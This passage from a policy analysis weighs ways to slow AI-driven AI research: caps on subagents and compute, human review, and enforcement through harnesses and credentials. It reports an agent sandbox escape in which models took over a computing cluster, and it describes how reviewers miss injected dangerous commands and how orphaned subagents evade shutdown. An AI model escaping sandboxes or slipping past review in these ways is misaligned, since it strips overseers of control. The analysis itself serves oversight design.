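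If progress is now twice as fast as before, METR's figures suggest that a limit could slow it by at most about 40 percent. Lorica gives METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. AI would then contribute 0.8 of the additional 1.0, so removing all AI help would reduce the pace from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times. A limit on agents starting agents would remove only part of that help, and none of these measures shows how large a part. METR found that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, and less from AI working on its own.

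Anthropic staff report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls and interviews described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If a twelvefold gain in labor only doubled the pace of progress, the exponent would be about 0.28, between the values that fit Redwood's guess and Anthropic's estimate. But people are poor judges of their own speed, and the average covers only users of that model, not the whole company.

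Compounding requires the growth rate to keep rising, so a doubled pace does not prove it either. A useful new tool can raise the rate just once. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident in that assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

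Agents have done less well on open-ended questions, where no program can score the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that running more agents won't help much if the agents lack judgment. OpenAI's records also suggest this, since high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of what its researchers' agents write.

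### When a limit would bind

A cap has no effect until someone wants more agents than it allows. The number of agents available to a laboratory is the number of people using them, times the sessions each person runs, times the agents per session. A per-session cap limits only the last of these.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Claude Code's default limit is 20 running subagents per session, so about 1,500 sessions could run that many, and 150 people could run those sessions if each ran ten. A cap of five subagents per session would raise the number of sessions needed to 6,000, and a complete ban on subagents would raise it to 30,000. A short script can start these sessions, so people would not have to start each one by hand.

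The average at OpenAI is even further from such a cap. Its 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday equal 24.8 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. But use is very uneven. The median researcher's agents use more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, compared with more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile. A cap of 20 would probably not affect most researchers but would restrict a few of the heaviest users, whose work may matter disproportionately to the pace of research.

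A loose cap could become restrictive later. If the number of agents at Anthropic doubled five times, it would reach 960,000. Running them in groups of 20 would take 48,000 sessions, which is hard to manage if a person has to brief each root agent. But by then a laboratory would have a strong reason to let software open the sessions instead.

### What developers would do instead

A laboratory facing a limit on subagents would look for substitutes, such as starting more root agents, letting each agent run longer, or spending more on improving each agent. A team of agents that runs eight hours a day could do three times as much by running 24 hours a day, with no more agents running at once.

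In the growth model, improving each agent can partly or fully offset a limit on the number of agents. If a rule fixes that number, n, the laboratory can use the computing power freed by efficiency gains to let existing agents think longer or try more answers, instead of running additional agents. Suppose an agent's quality is proportional to the compute it uses raised to the power h. Growth then accelerates when p(g + h) is greater than b. With p = 0.6, b = 0.5 and g = 0.5, this requires h to be above one-third. If h is 1, the limit has no effect on growth.

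The true value of h surely depends on the task. Tran and Kiela's finding that single agents matched or beat teams with the same number of thinking tokens suggests that h is high for short reasoning problems. h is probably much lower for jobs like the Bun port, where the gain came from working on many files at once. AI research contains both kinds of work. An agent that thinks longer may choose a better experiment, but it can't write and debug twenty experiments at once.

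OpenAI has published a rare example of substitution inside an AI company. On August 7, 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of concerns about the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the share of its chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. The share assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

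The restriction covered one model and was not a limit on agents, and a week is a short time. The chips may also have produced less valuable research on other models than they would have on Astra. But the change shows how quickly a company can move computing power to whatever a rule doesn't restrict.

The same rate of substitution would undo most of a tenfold cut in agents. If a laboratory could replace 85 percent of the agents it lost, it would still have 86.5 percent of its original labor. With p = 0.6, research effort would be about 92 percent of its original level, compared with about 25 percent if the laboratory replaced none of them. If it could replace only half, effort would be about 70 percent.

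A cap per person would close the easiest route, which is to open more sessions. If each researcher could have no more than 20 agents running, whoever or whatever started them, 30,000 agents would require 1,500 researchers. The number of agents could then grow only as fast as the company hired people. The cap would also have to assign every agent to a person. Otherwise a scheduled program could launch thousands that belonged to no one, much as OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents in July.

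A cap per person would not prevent the other substitutes. Each researcher's 20 agents could run all night on a better model. The agents could also send thousands of separate requests to a language model, which would not count as agents. A company might also give researchers' allowances to people who do no research.

### A cap on compute instead

A cap on total inference compute would cover all of these substitutes. In the growth model, a tenfold cut in compute again leaves about a quarter of the research effort, unless the laboratory can use the remaining compute more efficiently.

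But a cap at today's level would not stop the compounding. The growth model assumes a fixed supply of computing power, and growth still accelerates when p(1 + g) is greater than b. Each time the laboratory improves its software, it can run more agents on the same chips. The cap would only prevent it from adding still more agents by adding chips. If efficiency and the number of chips both doubled in a year, the laboratory could run four times as many agents, compared with twice as many under the cap.

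Under a compute cap, a regulator would have to halve the compute allowance every time software efficiency doubled to keep the amount of AI labor constant. That requires a good measure of efficiency, and METR's estimates for a single company range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace even with access to internal data. The main advantage of a fixed limit on the number of agents is that it doesn't need this adjustment. But it requires a reliable way to count agents, and the agents' quality can still rise.

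The two limits could work together. A compute cap would restrict longer runs and repeated sampling, while a cap on agents per person would keep efficiency gains from increasing the number of agents running at once. Individual agents could still improve under both limits, so acceleration would still be possible in the growth model if g were high enough.

A laboratory could also get around a cap that covered only inference by moving chips from running agents to training models and running experiments. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, this could even speed up research. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the Astra restrictions, writing that discussions of pace should consider how companies can best use the compute that new controls free up. A cap meant to slow AI research would therefore have to cover experiments and training too.

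The choice of what to cap would also affect safety work. According to Mint, in one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research. If that week was typical, Anthropic's safety work relies more on agents than its other research does. A limit on agents that didn't exempt safety work would then cut a larger share of safety research than of capability research, while cutting all research compute by the same percentage would not.

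## Human review as the slowest step

A laboratory could respond to a cap on agents by opening more sessions or letting each agent run longer, but it can't quickly find or train more people who understand the work. A rule requiring human review, in which a person examines a plan or result before work continues or anyone uses the result, would therefore tie the speed of research to how fast people read and think. How much it slowed research would depend on what reviewers had to check and how closely they looked when they had too much to review.

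### Four places for a reviewer

In the date-library migration, the engineer could approve each new agent before it starts. The engineer might notice that the billing subagent's brief leaves out the time-zone difference between the two libraries, or grants a tool the subagent doesn't need. This check can't catch anything the subagent does after it starts. An engineer who reads twelve briefs one at a time may also miss a conflict between two of them.

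Reviewing the orchestrator's plan lets the engineer see the whole division of work at once, so they can spot a missing group of files or decide that the company shouldn't replace the library at all. But the orchestrator writes the plan before any agent has worked through the files, so the plan won't mention the tangled tax module. One approval can also start a thousand agents as easily as twelve, so this kind of review hardly limits their number.

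Reviewing the combined result is the only way for the engineer to see everything the agents did. It can reveal the deleted test if the engineer opens the changed files instead of relying on the root agent's summary. It takes by far the most time, and it comes too late if an agent has already sent data to the wrong place.

The engineer could instead read a sample, say 12 of the 240 converted files. If the agents repeatedly make the same mistake with the new library, the engineer will probably see it in a dozen files, but will probably miss a single bad file. The sample can stay the same size however much the agents produce, so reviewing it slows them only if work stops when the sample contains errors.

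### The ceiling on speed

Suppose a share h of a job stays at human speed and AI does the rest s times as fast. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so:

Speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share at human speed (h) | s = 10 | s = 50 | No limit on s |
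|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If people do 10 percent of a job and AI agents do the rest 50 times as fast, the whole job goes about 8.5 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise the overall speedup only to 10. Cutting the human share to 1 percent, with agents still 50 times as fast, would raise it to about 34. Such a laboratory gains far more by trimming review than by improving its agents, so a review requirement would come under pressure when it started to slow the work.

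The formula assumes that the agents wait while the person reads. If they start the next job in the meantime, the maximum speedup at h = 10 percent rises from 8.5 to 10. The formula also assumes that review takes no longer than before, which is doubtful when nobody on the team wrote the code. If the human part takes twice as long, the speedup falls from 8.5 to about 4.6. Extra reviewers would raise it again, as long as they could divide the reading.

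### What one person can check

A person who spends ten minutes on each run can check 48 runs in an eight-hour day. A single session of 20 subagents can complete 960 half-hour runs in 24 hours, so checking every run would take 20 people.

By these numbers, each agent that runs around the clock needs one full-time reviewer. At OpenAI, where the average researcher had roughly one agent running day and night in August 2026, checking everything would fill each researcher's working day. A strict rule of this kind would act much like a cap on agents per person. A developer could also easily get around it by giving each agent a longer task and presenting the output as one item.

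Checking a random sample takes much less time than checking every item. If a fraction f of items are bad, a random sample of n items has a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of containing at least one bad item. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this reasoning to calculate how many checks an auditor needs. If a quarter of items are bad, 17 checks give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If 5 percent are bad, the auditor needs 90 checks for the same chance.

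One person who checks 48 of the day's 960 runs would have a better than 90 percent chance of finding a problem that affects 5 percent of them. If one run were bad, perhaps because someone had planted instructions in a file it read, the chance of picking it would be 5 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to test whether the process works, but it is unlikely to catch a rare, serious failure. Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes a bad run on seeing it.

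### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code.

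By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure in early 2025. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
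| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did not review less in total. If these shares and the growth in volume cover the same months, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. For a typical reviewer, approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

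If the company had required written comments on 39 percent of pull requests, and its reviewers had written no more comments than they did, volume could have grown about 1.7 times instead of 3.1. The rule would have cut final output by nearly half. The company chose the higher output, and late in the period it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Human review still caused some delay, since pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer than others to be merged after their first human review.

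Less human review caused no obvious short-term damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The measures also can't show whether AI reviewers made up for the lost human review or whether human reviewers had never caught much.

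The company is an unusually favorable case, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories. Its developers also chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. The researchers' main estimate of the gain from AI use itself is about 1.46 times, well below the raw doubling. The change in review is a plain count, so it doesn't depend on that estimate, but it comes from one firm.

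Public projects also show little recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. In both cases, someone may have read the code without leaving a record.

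### How closely people look

Claude Code's permission prompts provide the largest body of evidence on how people treat requests from agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of prompts to carry out an action. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks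 the commands, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low, and the fall during a session is what one would expect if people get tired of approving things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cautions that the automated check can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

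Inattentive reviewers have to check many more runs to find a bad one. If 5 percent of runs are bad, a reviewer who recognizes only 13.6 percent of the bad ones needs about 675 checks for a 99 percent chance of finding one, compared with about 90 for a reviewer who recognizes them all. The true number is probably much lower than 675, because reading a result for ten minutes is a different task from glancing at a command.

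Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they reject single actions. Part of the gap may be because plans are more often wrong or more a matter of taste. But plans also come up less often and are easier to judge against what the user wanted. Requests to start a subagent would be frequent and mostly routine, like permission prompts. A person asked to approve 960 of them in an eight-hour day would have to review two a minute and would pass the fiftieth within the first half hour.

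Some people supervise without approving anything in advance. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. Interrupting may well be a better use of attention, but it doesn't make the agent wait for human review, because the agent keeps working unless somebody steps in.

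### Where review does the most good

A company with few reviewers has to decide where in a chain of delegated tasks to put them. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works this out mathematically. Let q be the share of outputs that agents get right by themselves, k the share that a reviewer checks, and c the share of errors the reviewer catches and corrects in the outputs checked. Then:

Final quality = q + k(1 − q)c

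To reach a target quality p, the reviewer has to check at least this share:

k = (p − q) / ((1 − q)c)

In Azevedo's example, agents get 55 percent of outputs right and reviewers catch 65 percent of errors. To raise quality to the target of 80 percent, reviewers have to check 85 percent of outputs. For the 960 daily runs, that means about 820 checks, which requires 17 people. Checking every output would raise quality only to about 84 percent, so these reviewers could not meet a 90 percent target. If a heavy load reduced their catch rate to 30 percent, checking every output would bring quality to less than 69 percent. Azevedo's model holds the catch rate constant, but the evidence on tired testers makes that assumption hard to accept.

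The position of an error matters as much as the amount of review. Azevedo recommends improving the early steps of a chain first, because every later step builds on them. When one agent's output goes to many others, correcting that output protects them all. In the migration, adding the time-zone difference to the root agent's plan takes one sentence, whereas finding the errors caused by omitting it could mean searching the work of twelve subagents. When several branches depend on the same source and later join, a reviewer should check both the source and the point where the branches join. In one simulation, quality at that point fell by 29 percent when the shared source failed.

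Successful review can also hide how weak the agents are, which Azevedo calls masking. Suppose agents are right 66.7 percent of the time and reviewers fix 70 percent of their errors. The finished work is then right 90 percent of the time. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agents are reliable and cut the review that was fixing their errors. To avoid this, a company has to record how often the agents were right before review.

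Azevedo tested these ideas mainly in simulations, along with one partly reconstructed workflow, so the numbers are illustrative. The advice to check early steps first still seems sound, and it fits the way Sumner supervised the Bun port. But the method is meant to reach a given quality with as little review as possible. A company that followed it would need fewer human hours for each unit of work and could go faster, which is nearly the opposite of what a regulator would want if review were meant to slow the work.

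### Does review set the pace or become a formality?

The case for requiring human review is that it keeps people in charge of the direction of research. A person who reads a result before the next experiment starts can decide that a line of work is too dangerous or not worth pursuing, which a check for faulty code can't do. The requirement also limits speed without anyone having to count agents. Anthropic expects review to limit speed even without a rule. Its *When AI builds itself*, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, predicts that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

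The counterargument is that companies tend to remove bottlenecks. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic already runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says Anthropic is pushing toward a stage of AI adoption in which Claude would start most of the agents, hundreds or thousands would run, and people would step in only for exceptions. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

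Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an oversight gap in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents could narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine work, leaving detailed logs, and making fewer errors than people. But they could widen it by producing more work to check and leaving fewer people with the hands-on knowledge to check it. Chan and colleagues also point out that a company may not use the oversight capacity it has, because of cost or neglect. They propose that companies track how researchers spend their time and, after finding a defect, check how much human and automated review the work had received.

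At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gap in human review widened, and AI reviewers filled part of it. Whether that is a loss depends on what the review is for. If it is meant to catch dangerous commands, Anthropic's test suggests that an automated check can do far better than a distracted person. If it is meant to hold down the pace, even a very good AI reviewer defeats the purpose. In the example above, handing nine-tenths of the human share to AI roughly quadruples the speedup. A rule could require both kinds of review, though only the human review would slow the work.

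A minimum reading time would be harder to evade than a rule that only required approval, though a person can leave a page open for ten minutes without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless and propose testing comprehension directly. Independent auditors inside a laboratory would pick a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method. The people responsible would then explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, somewhat like a thesis defense. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

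For every important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to show that they understood it adequately when the team approved the work. Nobody would have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands. If the team failed, the laboratory would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release.

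This approach suits large teams of agents because the audit covers a whole piece of work, even one that took hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the agents and accepted their results is accountable for that work. The pace would then depend on how much the staff could understand, and agents don't shorten the time that takes. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well than those who didn't.

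The proposal also has weaknesses. No laboratory has tried it, as far as its designers know. A team can fully understand its work and still miss a subtle flaw. The limit on pace would do little to slow repetitive work, since one person can understand an experiment that a thousand agents each run with different settings. The plan also relies on auditors with as much expertise as the researchers and long-term access to the laboratory's code and people.

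### People and AI as joint researchers

In all of these arrangements, people check the agents' work after it is done. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a paper written at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that people and AI should work together throughout. They want developers to build AI whose purpose is to do research with people, from choosing a problem to designing experiments and analyzing errors. They propose new benchmarks to measure how well AI collaborates on research, and training to improve that skill, much as developers have improved AI's coding by targeting it.

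They argue that joint work is safer because people who take part at each step have more chances to steer. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal for a long time before anyone noticed. Joint work would also make the research easier to understand, because people who helped choose an experiment already know its purpose.

Weston and Foerster also claim that joint research would be faster. Past advances in AI came from new data and new methods that people found only after many wrong turns, and they argue that people and AI are currently good at quite different things. By the speedup formula with s at 50, research that leaves 10 percent of the work to people runs at 8.5 times the old speed, while fully automated research runs at 50 times. Joint research therefore makes faster progress only if human involvement makes each unit of work at least 5.9 times as valuable.

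Joint research by people and AI may be faster than autonomous research while agents lack judgment, as the two case studies on unpublished papers suggest they do, and while AI helps mainly by assisting people, as METR found at Anthropic. But Weston and Foerster offer no experiment that compares the two, and they expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. As it does, the speed advantage of joint research should shrink and eventually disappear. A laboratory that had kept people involved for speed would then need another reason to do so.

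## Existing rules, proposals and who could enforce a limit

A rule could keep people involved in AI research even after involving them no longer made it faster. But through December 2026, no government appears to have tried to slow AI progress by limiting how many agents an AI agent may create. The main proposals for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is technically possible, don't cap subagents either. They would restrict what AI systems may improve, how soon a company may use a new model for research, or how capable a model may become.

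### Proposals to slow automated research

The proposal closest to a limit on spawning is a red line that scientists, including Turing Award winners, agreed on in Beijing in March 2024. Under it, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new AI systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. Read literally, this could apply to the date-library migration if the subagents ran on the same model as the root agent. The scientists were more likely thinking of a system that copies itself onto new machines or builds its own successor.

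The red line also leaves open what counts as approval. An engineer who leaves the spawning tool switched on has arguably approved every subagent in advance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also finds the criteria for meaningful approval unclear. It proposes four safeguards that came out of a workshop with 20 participants. One is for AI companies to use tools that detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorized training run or using large amounts of inference to find ways around oversight. Such tools could expose an agent that secretly started a thousand others, but a thousand subagents doing what the company wanted would not count as misuse.

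Clymer and colleagues want these tools in place by the time agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. They define that as the point where giving up agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't request a particular measure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined the letter in a report and called the term "pacing" vague. IFP proposed a conditional version, in which analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If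 a company crossed a threshold, policy would give it an incentive to move people and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. None of IFP's 23 recommendations is a limit on agents creating agents. Most concern information, government expertise, security and ways of verifying what AI companies do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal on November 30, 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

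The delay from such a rule is shorter than the wait, because the laboratory keeps working with its older model. Suppose the new model makes research m times as fast as the old one. During a wait of W days, the laboratory does what the new model would have helped it do in W/m days, so:

Days lost = W × (1 − 1/m)

If a new model makes research 1.25 times as fast (m = 1.25), a 14-day wait sets research back 2.8 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 18 days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the losses are 7 and 45 days. Each new model brings another wait, so the rule slows research most when models improve by large steps or arrive often.

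A regulator enforcing a waiting period doesn't need to count agents, because it applies equally to one agent and to ten thousand. But the waiting period doesn't limit teams of agents running on the older model, or on the new one once the wait is over.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, instead proposes evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The plan favors measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A perplexity threshold would not account for teams of agents, because a thousand agents running one model have the same score as a single agent.

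Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would instead outlaw what Casar calls "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, supports the bill's aim but argues that Congress should also regulate agents' powers, such as running code, spending money or reaching outside networks, because officials can observe these more easily than intelligence. Its proposed controls, including rate limits and human approval for high-impact actions, would tighten as an agent gained powers. Regulating powers comes closer to limiting delegation than a capability threshold does, but regulators would have to treat access to models as a separate power, or agents could use code to create subagents.

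### What laws, standards and company policies require

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. It also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company could meet all of these duties while its agents created thousands of other agents.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It also covers catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models, which matters here because companies run most AI research agents internally. A developer might therefore have to disclose that a swarm of agents got out of control,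 but the law doesn't limit the size of the swarm.

Rules written specifically for agents mostly concern identity and responsibility. Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and has since updated it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the framework says that organizations should decide which actions need human approval, allow for the fact that reviewers get tired, and back them up with automated monitoring. In some of the framework's case studies, organizations don't let agents take the riskiest actions at all. Each organization decides whether starting a subagent needs approval.

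Australia's federal government added guidance on agents to its technical standard for AI in June 2026. Under that guidance, each agent should have a unique identity and access only to the information and tools it needs. NIST, the US federal standards agency, published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organizations might identify AI agents, authorize their actions and keep records of them. Work of this kind could show which person a subagent acts for, but it does not limit how many subagents act for that person.

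The leading AI companies' safety policies treat automated research as a risk and set capability thresholds for it. Crossing a threshold generally leads to stronger security, more safeguards or a fuller account of the risks. None of the published policies appears to cap how many agents a researcher's agent may start. The product defaults described earlier do cap subagents, but for other reasons. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a rare case of a company restricting its own use of AI in research to control the pace.

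### What a harness can enforce

The harness is the natural first place to enforce a limit, because ordinary requests for subagents pass through it. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that gives each agent one of three spawning permissions. An agent may start no children, only children that end when the call that started them returns, or children that persist. Before admitting a child, the harness looks up the parent's permissions in a ledger. If the request exceeds them, the harness refuses the whole request instead of trimming it. A person sets the root agent's permissions, and no agent can rewrite them.

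A regulator could build a limit on pace from settings like these. It might allow short-lived helpers freely but require human approval for child agents that persist, since a persistent agent can run a project of its own. The log would record who created each agent and the agent's permissions and budget. An inspector would also need some assurance that the company runs the same harness it showed during the inspection.

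Stopping agents that are already running can be harder than refusing to let them be created. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which somebody terminates a supervising agent but its subagents keep running with nobody governing them. To prevent this, the order to stop has to reach every agent below the supervisor. *AgentKernel* (2026) would make this automatic by moving delegation out of the agents' own software and into a trusted layer beneath them. That layer enforces a depth limit and gives each child a credential, a digital proof of what it may do, that expires no later than its parent's. If an operator revokes the parent's credential, every credential below it becomes invalid at the same time.

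The harness can't monitor calls that bypass it, such as a script's call to a model through an API. One way to cover these calls is to have an intermediary hold the credentials for outside services instead of the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers designs of this kind. The agent requests an operation, and the intermediary checks the agent's permission before carrying it out. If every route from the migration's root agent to a language model ran through such an intermediary, all 240 requests from the row-by-row program would pass through it. The intermediary could count them, deduct them from the root agent's budget or refuse them, without anyone having to decide whether each request had created an agent.

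This works only if the agent has no other way out. IFP reports that in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and took over one of the company's computing clusters. A limit that depends on a sandbox fails if the agent escapes, and the most capable agents, whose labor is the most important for a pacing rule to restrain, are also the most likely to escape.

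### Credentials that pass from parent to child

Credentials, like the signed certificates described earlier, can extend a limit beyond one harness. OAuth, the usual standard for granting software limited access to an account, suits this poorly. Its designers did not plan for chains of agents delegating to other agents. Ibrahim and Li point out that an OAuth token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it, and that such a chain would need several nested tokens.

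Newer designs build the chain into the credential. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a parent agent asks a trusted software layer for a child credential. The software traces the parent's credential back to a root authority and checks that the child's permissions do not exceed the parent's and that the tree has not reached its depth limit. It then creates a signing key for the child and records the child's link to the parent.

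Revocation must account for agents with more than one parent. If several teams in a company share a testing agent, stopping it when one team's project ends would interrupt the other teams' work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that treats delegation as a network, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority still reaches it. Under a rule on pace, withdrawing one person's approval may therefore not stop an agent that somebody else has also approved.

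If a repository verifies a subagent's credential only at the start of a job, the subagent can keep working for hours after an operator revokes the credential. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends checking the credential again at every privileged action, and warns against treating another agent's output as proof of authorization.

Blycha and colleagues go furthest in connecting credentials to law. Their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) gives each agent a registry entry that ties it to a responsible person or company. If an agent creates another, the new agent must have its own entry from its first act, with a credential derived from its creator's. The organization using the agents writes a policy stating whether an agent may create others, for what purpose, how many and to what depth. Software checks each creation against that policy before it happens.

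AULA includes a mechanism that could slow a team's growth. Agents refer difficult decisions to the responsible person, and a large team might refer more than one person can handle. The organization sets a maximum rate of referrals for the whole team. If the team exceeds it, the software narrows what the team may do or stops it from creating more agents until the person has caught up. No agent may approve a request from an agent it created. Human review would then directly limit the team's size. But Blycha and colleagues designed AULA to settle who is liable for what agents do, and an organization could set its limits as high as it liked unless a law capped them. The researchers have not yet tested the architecture in practice and describe simulations as future work.

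They acknowledge that the scheme has limits. An agent that another agent starts outside this structure has no registry entry, so it has no derived credential to present. Banks, airlines and other participating businesses can refuse to deal with it, and an operator can revoke the agent that created it. None of this would stop somebody from running an unregistered agent on their own hardware.

Outside companies can strongly restrain an agent that shops or trades by refusing to deal with it if it lacks credentials. Refusal would have little effect on AI research, because a subagent that tests training methods inside a laboratory may never need a bank or an airline, and the laboratory owns the chips, data and model it does need. Credentials would restrain this work only if the laboratory's own computing clusters checked them before running a job.

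### Model suppliers and cloud companies

A company that supplies a model through an API can see requests that a customer's harness doesn't report. It knows which account sent each request and how many tokens the model processed. When the supplier's own servers start the subagents, as in OpenAI's multi-agent API, it also knows the tree of which agent started which. Otherwise, 240 requests from one agent's program may look much like 240 requests from employees of the same firm, so to apply a limit to each tree, the supplier would need every request to carry a verified label identifying the root agent. A customer could still divide the work between two suppliers, and neither would see the whole tree.

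Cloud companies that rent out the chips know who the customer is, how many chips the customer has and how hard the chips are working. They usually can't see what a customer runs, such as whether a cluster at full load is training one model or running ten thousand agents. IFP wants government and industry to develop better verification methods, including test sites for AI hardware and a fully verifiable data center, so it evidently considers current methods inadequate.

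The table shows what each party could see if the root agent in the migration got its files converted in five different ways.

| Route | Harness | Model supplier | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning tool | Each subagent, its parent and its brief | Requests and tokens | Busy chips |
| Program that calls the same supplier | A program running | Requests, perhaps from another account | Busy chips |
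| Program that calls a second supplier | A program running | Requests, but only the second supplier sees them | Busy chips |
| Downloaded model on rented chips | A program running | Nothing | A customer renting busy chips |
| Downloaded model on the company's own chips | A program running | Nothing | Nothing |

When a frontier AI company runs its own models on its own chips, neither a supplier nor a cloud company can serve as an independent check on it.

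### Inside a company, and the outsiders who check it

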